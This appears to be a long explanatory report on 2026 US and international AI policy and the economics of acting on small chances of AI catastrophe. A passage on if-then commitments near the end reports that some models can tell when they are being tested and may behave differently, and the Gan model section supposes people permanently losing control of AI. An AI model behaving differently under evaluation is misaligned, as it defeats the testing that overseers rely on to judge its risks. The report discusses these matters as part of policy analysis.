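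At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On October 4, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump said the task force would keep America in the lead and improve Americans' lives, but he did not give it the job of preventing a catastrophe. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

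Reuters reported in early November that Trump now said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which they had to manage carefully. News organisations quote his next remark differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

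The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would extend to strong American laws, while opposition to "globalist" regulation might cover only international ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took him to mean international regulation, which fits the audience. But in both versions he also rejected "anything to control and stifle" AI, so a strong domestic law would have been unwelcome either way. After talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). His tone had changed much more than his policy over the two months.

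Members of Congress have gone further, at least on paper. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer on December 4, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
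| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If the AI Futures forecast is right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, the measures would start too late to govern its arrival.

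António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked on November 23 for a global framework within a year to manage AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can't compel any government to agree to one. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign.

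### Is it regulatory capture?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

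Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". This is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he said its strategy was based on "fear-mongering".

Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint. In September, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule can't both protect Anthropic from competition and bankrupt it, so at least one of the two men must be wrong about any given proposal.

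The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, because rivals whose models fell below the threshold could use the time to catch up. If every company had to wait equally, though, the leader would keep its lead. Large companies can bear the fixed costs of outside testing more easily than small ones, although lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did for the heaviest duties in SB 53.

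Sacks's charge of capture fits an earlier bill better than it fits the November plan. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, required no licence for evaluators, and overridden some state laws. Those terms would have suited a large AI company. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The November plan would give the government considerably more power, so a critic who calls it capture needs to explain which of its rules would help Anthropic and how.

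### What else moved officials

The U.S. government's most forceful action on advanced AI in 2026 came before the autumn's warnings. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. Coxon resigned in September, so his warning can't explain these actions.

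Much of the June order dealt with hacking. According to PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development*, the order gave the Treasury and security agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and decide which to fix first. It also aimed to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials had strong evidence that AI could find such flaws, and their concern about this did not depend on any view about superintelligence.

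Rivalry with China has led officials to loosen some rules and tighten others. Business Standard reported that, days before Trump rejected regulation while in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department issued a rule under which data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to supply customers with advanced American chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in those countries.

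Domestic politics had also turned against AI before extinction became a major subject. Axios pointed out in September that Americans already disliked AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, however, that officials and lobbyists largely decide policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly, and that without a mass movement the United States would by default speed up AI development. They cite new political funds for electing legislators who want to avoid regulating AI. Three rival proposals in Congress suggest that this default is weaker than in 2025, but the prediction stands unless one of them passes.

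One way to separate these causes is to ask which worry each provision addresses. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions follows naturally from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would do little about electricity bills or biased software, and makes most sense as a response to forecasts of AI that rapidly improves itself. The same is true of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes", quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), is harder to trace to one worry. He wanted mandatory safeguards and testing to prevent "grave harm", and almost any of these worries could have prompted those demands.

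Catastrophe forecasts have therefore very probably shaped what some of the proposals contain. Whether they will help any of them pass is unknown.

### Experiments and surveys with officials

Only an experiment can reliably show how a message affects legislators, and the best one on AI took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the experiment, in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received at random a story about AI, expert information about AI, or only background on the think tank. The stories and expert information stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

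Offices engaged 28% more with expert information than with the background email, and 34% more with stories. The difference between 28% and 34% is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases. If 10% of offices had responded to the background email, for example, about 13% would have responded to a story. Offices were as interested in ethics as in competition, and those in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

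The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention, which is the first step in putting a subject on the agenda, but not that it would change a vote. It also didn't test warnings of extinction. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples stories about competition with China and about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A story about human extinction might attract more attention, or it might seem absurd to a busy office.

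Warnings can also get lawmakers' attention without winning their agreement. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021), an article on childcare policy, says in its full title that stories "can undermine state legislator support". Uncertainty may also hinder extinction warnings. *Salience, Scientific Uncertainty, and the Agenda-Setting Power*, a study of state bills on genetically modified food, HPV vaccination and indoor tanning, found that lawmakers introduced more bills on prominent issues but fewer when the press reported more scientific uncertainty. A warning like Coxon's makes AI more prominent but also draws attention to how much experts disagree. On this evidence, the first effect would tend to increase the number of AI bills and the second to reduce it.

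Surveys show what officials think but not why. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to create significant risks for society over the coming decades. The extinction statement was published during the second survey, but ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier, so the surveys can't show which of the two caused any change in officials' views. Local officials also have little power over the companies that build the most advanced models.

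CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to national political figures as well as to constituents, especially politically engaged members of their own party. Trump's posts could therefore affect state laws even though he cannot veto them.

Jacobson and colleagues studied how issues become partisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they invited, and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Members of both parties often cooperated at first, partly because AI was not yet associated with either party and sponsors could attach a bill to the least contentious policy area. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised, as proposals moved from studying AI to firm regulation, and as AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on.

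Climate change is one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, so Trump's comparison could have this effect on extinction warnings. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, but most of that gap may have opened before he made the comparison. Legislators' votes on the three proposals would be a better test. If Republicans who supported state AI laws before September 2026 vote against similar ones in 2027, and explain their votes by comparing AI warnings to climate warnings, Trump's comparison was probably part of the reason.

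## The case that a small chance of catastrophe justifies action now

A legislator doesn't have to believe that AI will probably kill everyone to vote for one of the three proposals in Congress. People insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down, and the usual argument for acting on AI likewise needs only a small chance of catastrophe. It has five premises:

1. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is not negligible.
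2. The loss would be immense, and nobody could reverse it.
3. Some action available now would lower the chance.
4. That action would cost less than the expected loss it prevents.
5. Later action may come too late.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss, *r* the fraction of the risk that a policy removes and *C* the policy's cost. The policy reduces expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*). A larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify the same policy. But a policy that removes none of the risk is not worth its cost, however likely the catastrophe is.

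Without the fifth premise, a government could agree with the rest and still wait for better evidence. The economist Li Gan (2026) gives one reason for the premise in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which is that a pause in AI development can't undo risks that people ran before it began.

### Why large stakes lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price uses the phrase "big bang, low bar" to mean that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In an example Price borrows from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than running a needless test. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

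Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers at the agency thought the risk was about one in 100.

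Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried participants, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is 38,000 times Price's limit.

A rate per flight and a risk per century are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that a better comparison would be unlikely to close it. A more serious limitation is that Price's principle addresses when to take a risk seriously, but not what to do about it. A danger well above Price's threshold clearly deserves investigation. Whether it also justifies halting a technology depends on how much danger that would remove and what would be lost by halting it.

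### The same policy at 1% and at 0.01%

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the United States, and that a policy would remove a tenth of this risk. Among 335 million Americans, the policy would save 335,000 lives on average (335 million × 0.01 × 0.1). At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.35 trillion, or $10,000 per American. If the chance is 0.01%, the same policy would save 3,350 lives on average, worth $33.5 billion, or $100 per American.

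The $10 million is close to the "value of a statistical life" that American agencies use. They estimate that value mostly from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and should expect one more death.

The table compares policies of different cost, assuming that each would remove a tenth of the risk. The cheapest is a decade of research and governance work on AI safety, for which Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The other costs are shares of American GDP, which is assumed to be $85,000 per person.

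| Policy | Total cost | Lowest risk that justifies it | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research for a decade | $10 billion | 0.003% | Yes | Yes |
| A slowdown costing 1% of GDP for one year | $285 billion | 0.085% | Yes | No |
| Measures costing 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $2.85 trillion | 0.85% | Barely | No |
| A halt costing 5% of GDP a year for ten years | $14.2 trillion | 4.3% | No | No |

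The hundredfold change in risk does not affect the case for research. Rules that cost companies little, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, should also remain justified if they reduce the risk by any noticeable amount. But the change reverses the conclusion about whether to accept a slowdown large enough to measurably reduce national income.

How well a policy works matters as much as how likely the catastrophe is. If the halt removed 90% of the risk instead of 10%, it would be worth its cost at any risk above about 0.5%. If the research removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth its cost only if the risk were at least 0.3%. The illustration leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations, so it understates the value of every policy. It also leaves out the benefits that a slower AI industry would fail to deliver, so it understates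 the cost of the slowdown and the halt.

### What economists have calculated

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley want governments to treat catastrophes like any other threat to life. They propose a set of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $646 billion to Americans, even with the lowest official value of a life ($7 million), a high yearly discount rate of 7% and no benefit until the end of the decade.

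The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know of ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. More than nine-tenths of the costs they list are for pandemics, so the total shows little about AI. On the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has measured whether AI safety research meets it.

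In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the best level of spending. He starts from the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

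Jones's answer changes sharply with the inputs. At a risk of 0.5%, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP, and at 0.1% it is zero. It is also zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main case. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. In the main case it prevents about $3, but with a risk ten times smaller it would prevent only about 30 cents. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, in which the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero a third of the time.

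Jones's model would justify enormous spending if the chance of extinction by 2050 were 1.1%, as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated, but none if it were 0.03%, as the superforecasters estimated. Jones also assumes that people will develop AI, so his model can support spending on protection but not a slowdown.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if the risk of catastrophe is about 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But this is what the planner would give up to remove the risk completely and permanently, which no existing policy can do, so the figure doesn't show how much money could usefully be spent on safety.

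### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan, who gave up the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms, still objects to basing policy on the probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI. Insurers extrapolate from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the danger from huge asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. The third way is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

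A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores that the first is better under the logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

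Critics' deeper objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and "some forecasters guessed 3%" is a poor one. Critics also suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it.

Price replies that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Molly Hickman of Metaculus makes a similar case in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), and adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy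 on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of extinction, so a good short-range record does little to show whose extinction forecast is right.

A better reply is that a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the level that would justify a particular policy, not its exact probability. A risk researcher quoted in Marcus's newsletter recommends working out these thresholds before arguing about p(doom). In the table above, the threshold for the research programme is 0.003%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 are both far above that, so a government could fund the research without deciding who is right. For measures costing 1% of GDP a year, the threshold of 0.85% lies between the two forecasts, so the government would have to decide which one to rely on.

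Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both groups may be wildly wrong. If the true risk is one in a million, removing a tenth of it is worth only $335 million to Americans, and every policy in the table fails the cost-benefit test. Thresholds reduce the need for a precise estimate of the risk, but justifying a policy still requires some evidence that the risk is above its threshold.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs an extremely strong case, because being wrong could lead to billions of deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think anyone who wants to restrict people needs the strong case, because the restriction is certain and the danger is speculative. Price's rule seems right for a research grant, which restricts nobody. But halting AI development wrongly and failing to halt it when necessary could both be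 extremely harmful, so a decision about a halt requires estimating those harms, whoever bears the burden of proof.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Suppose a stranger promises to save ten quadrillion lives if you hand over your wallet. Even if you think the promise has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected number of lives saved is 10,000, so you should pay if you decide by expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a good reason to believe in God. If warnings about AI rest on the same arithmetic, anyone could justify any policy by imagining a large enough disaster.

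*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people who work in AI safety usually give extinction a chance of 10%, 20% or 50%, which are ordinary probabilities. Price answers the objection in the same way. But *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a forum post from April 2026, points out that what matters is the probability that an action makes a difference, not the probability of the disaster. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying the stranger will change anything is still minute.

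A government policy can pass this stricter test. In the illustration, the policy has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe if the risk is 1%, and a one in 100,000 chance if the risk is 0.01%. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that societies routinely insure against and try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. One person's donation or career is much less likely to prevent the catastrophe, so a comment on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* separates what an individual should do from what would be good policy.

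Counting only people who are alive now also limits how much a government should spend to remove a tiny risk. At $10 million per life, the lives of all 335 million Americans are worth $3.35 quadrillion, so the country should pay no more than $3,350 to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk to all of them. The limit disappears if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley reject that version as a basis for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept, such as cutting pensions and medical care, for minuscule reductions in risk.

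Critics of particle accelerators used similar arithmetic when some people feared that a collision might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, multiplied $5 million by the world's population, began to add the value of future lives, and found that the result looked "extremely unfavorable" for the accelerators. Physicists had a good answer, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody can point to a similar natural experiment with superintelligence, so the fear is harder to dismiss, though that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

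### Actions that might make things worse

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a different solution. One stranger might reward you for paying, but another might punish you for it, and these tiny chances cancel when nothing makes one outcome more likely than the other. Likewise, in AI policy, the third premise fails if an action is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it.

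Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it cuts the risk by only 2%, and its value in the 1% case falls from $3.35 trillion to $670 billion. At even odds it is worth nothing. The worry that a policy might backfire is realistic. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* notes that most people in AI safety think some respected projects in their own field increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones.

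Gan's model shows how slowing AI development could do harm. The danger from having a powerful AI system in use builds up month by month. Training each stronger system adds further danger, regardless of how quickly developers move from one system to the next. A slowdown spreads the same sequence of systems over more months, so by itself it increases the total danger. It helps only if researchers use the extra time to make later systems safer.

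The model's results therefore depend most on how much safety research can achieve, which nobody knows. Gan takes most of the figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. The risk could fall to 8% if a developer first spent a period using all its computing power for safety research, then followed its original development path with every milestone delayed by the length of that period. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But if the productivity of safety research is less than about 57% of the model's fitted figure, no rule can keep the risk below roughly 1% a month while delaying AI by no more than a year. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year, which Price would presumably consider much too high.

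Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

The AI Futures Project's own plan illustrates the downsides of acting now. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and use the time to solve alignment. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans are in paid work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

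*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that an attempt to carry out the plan could fail or destroy things the critic values. One worry is that governments would gain sweeping surveillance powers and ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One defender of the plan replied that it would still work without the ban and with more privacy for users. He accepted that the two governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought the other proposed plans had the same weakness.

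The expected-loss argument can include the danger of permanent tyranny, and its supporters should insist that it does. Under the standard definition, permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe. A treaty that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by the same amount would leave total existential risk unchanged. The danger of tyranny is as hard to estimate as the danger from AI, so anyone who rejects estimates of AI risk as guesswork can't use an estimate of the risk of tyranny to settle the matter.

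Slower development would also delay any cures and wealth AI could bring. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of technologies that improve and extend their lives. The fourth premise is much easier to defend for research and testing, which cause little delay, than for a long halt.

### Choosing policies that suit many timelines

Governments can depend less on any single forecast by choosing policies that work whether powerful AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2050. Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 for this purpose. The office combined six major uncertainties about AI in different ways to write five contrasting futures. It left out any action by the British government so that officials could test their own ideas against each future. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends twenty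 policies for Europe, chosen to perform well across futures that range from a plateau in AI progress to machines that improve themselves.

Incident reporting is a good candidate for action now, since regulators would learn from it at any speed of progress. The SAFE AI Act would work less well on short timelines because of its 18-month delay. A crash programme that assumed superintelligence would arrive in 2027 could waste a lot of money if superintelligence arrived in 2050.

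A policy that suits every timeline can still be a mistake. An indefinite halt would stop dangerous AI whenever it was due, but if AI isn't dangerous, the halt would be a pure loss. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the point about uncertainty added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Few policies meet both standards, and those that do may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

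The method also depends on probabilities. Suppose one policy scores 3 in each of three futures, while another scores 20 in a future where AI rapidly improves itself and nothing in the other two. The second does better on average if the chance of rapid self-improvement is above 15%. Officials who choose the first because it works in all three futures have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the chance is lower than that or that avoiding failure matters more than the average result. They have also assumed that the real future will resemble one of the three.

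### Using a scenario to test a policy

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks anyone proposing a policy to write a detailed, plausible story in which a government adopts it and the world gets better as a result. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. If no one can write such a story, the proposal is probably flawed.

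A writer who argues that America should beat China to AGI also has to say what America would do with its lead, such as sabotage Chinese laboratories, offer China a deal or enjoy faster growth until China catches up. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause might prevent smaller harms, but it would do little to change the choice a company faces in *AI 2027*, between using an AI it may not be able to control and losing its lead to a Chinese rival.

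The method also exposed a problem in the group's plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that programmed better than any human. They then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they rewrote the story to include an urgent programme to develop it. This is good evidence that the exercise can improve a plan. It also supports the fifth premise, since a government that waits until it wants a treaty may have no way to enforce one.

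A scenario follows only one path, however. If a story depends on ten developments, each with an independent 80% chance, it has only about an 11% chance of coming true. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends some of the plan's surprising turns by arguing that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely. This is a fair defence of the story, but it doesn't give us reason to think that these particular surprises will happen. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can become too attached to one scenario, or become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. It recommends testing policies against many scenarios.

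The plan's outcome depends partly on its assumptions about technology. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, points out that the plan assumes there will be many AI systems of similar strength, which the reviewer considers about 70% likely, and lie detectors that work on both people and machines. If the lie detectors don't work, governments will find it much harder to know whether an AI, or another government, is keeping its promises.

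Political assumptions are easier to overlook. A reader of *AI 2040* noticed that American leaders in the story accept the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that the government never takes over the AI companies outright. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that every scenario makes unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause development and who will obey without being forced. A third doubted that leaders such as Trump act in their countries' interests. The group replied that relying on a major government or company to act against its own interests weakens a plan, but need not rule it out if there is good reason to expect such behaviour.

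Plan A's dates could also be wrong. The group wrote the plan before its November update moved its forecasts earlier. If the newer forecast is right, a treaty that depends on persuading leaders by 2028 would come after AI had begun to automate its own development, and the group would have to test the plan again with an earlier start.

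## The case for waiting and the cost of delay

People give three independent reasons for not restricting AI now. Some want better evidence of danger first. Others say that delay itself leads to deaths, because advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing. And some executives suggest that AI will soon create so much wealth, or solve so many problems, that there is little point in saving for retirement or limiting emissions today.

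### What it is worth to wait for evidence

Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $30 billion, and there is a 20% chance that AI will do $200 billion of damage next year unless it is restricted. Restricting AI now is worthwhile on the expected-loss argument, because 20% of $200 billion is $40 billion, which is more than the restriction would cost. But suppose researchers will know by the end of this year whether the danger is real. A government that waits will then pay for the restriction only if it is needed, at an average cost of 0.2 × $30 billion, or $6 billion. Waiting therefore saves $24 billion on average compared with acting now. Economists call this saving option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

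The saving shrinks if the damage can happen during the wait. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before the evidence arrives, causing harm that nobody can undo. The average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, becomes

0.2 × [200*q* + 30(1 − *q*)].

Acting now, at a cost of $30 billion, is better than waiting only if *q* is above about 71%, so a government could reasonably wait even if the risk is fairly large. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, however, acting now is better whenever *q* is above 1.2%. The threshold would be far lower still for human extinction.

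Waiting also has to produce evidence. Another year without extinction hardly changes the estimated risk, so a government that waits without paying for tests and research may learn little.

Option value can also be a reason to delay AI itself. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out an early version of the idea in 1974 and used it to argue for caution about developing wild land, since development can happen later but can't easily be reversed. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites a similar result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology late if some of its harms are irreversible. Supporters of AI can reply that a ban may be hard to lift. The argument favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo, and the two sides disagree about which that is.

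### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why governments find it hard to decide when to regulate a technology. Early on, they could change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, some doctors objected to leaded petrol when it went on sale in the 1920s, but the best evidence that low exposure harms children came about half a century later, when cars all over the world ran on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

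AI has already shown both problems. American rules written in 2023 singled out models by the computing power used to train them. Within two years, developers were getting large improvements by letting models reason for longer after training, which the rules did not measure. Control can also come too late, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

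The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous capability may arrive before they are prepared. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later, and incident reporting and compulsory testing fit that advice well.

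### Promises with a trigger

An if-then commitment is a compromise between acting now and waiting. A developer or government decides in advance which safeguard it will apply if a specified capability or warning sign appears, and it doesn't bear the burden of that safeguard until then. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky promoted the idea with the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If tests show that a model has this ability, the developer must ensure that ordinary users can't easily access it.

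At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. A year later, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In terms of the example above, commitments like these keep most of the option value and lower *q*, because nobody has to spend months negotiating a response after the evidence arrives.

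A trigger works only if somebody notices that a model has reached it. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, and testers sometimes underestimate a model because they haven't found the best way to prompt it. If five developers each build a dangerous model, and each test has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes undetected. A model could also improve so quickly that it passes the trigger between tests.

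Companies can also weaken their voluntary promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell short, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, but companies face the most pressure to relax such promises when the race is closest, and only a law would bind every competitor.

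Even crude tests are useful if people act on the results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a developer who knows that a new system's chance of causing catastrophe is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, but not which one. The system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 95% risk would pass three in a row once in 8,000 attempts, compared with 51% of the time for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Three passes would therefore nearly rule out a 95% risk but do little to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one.

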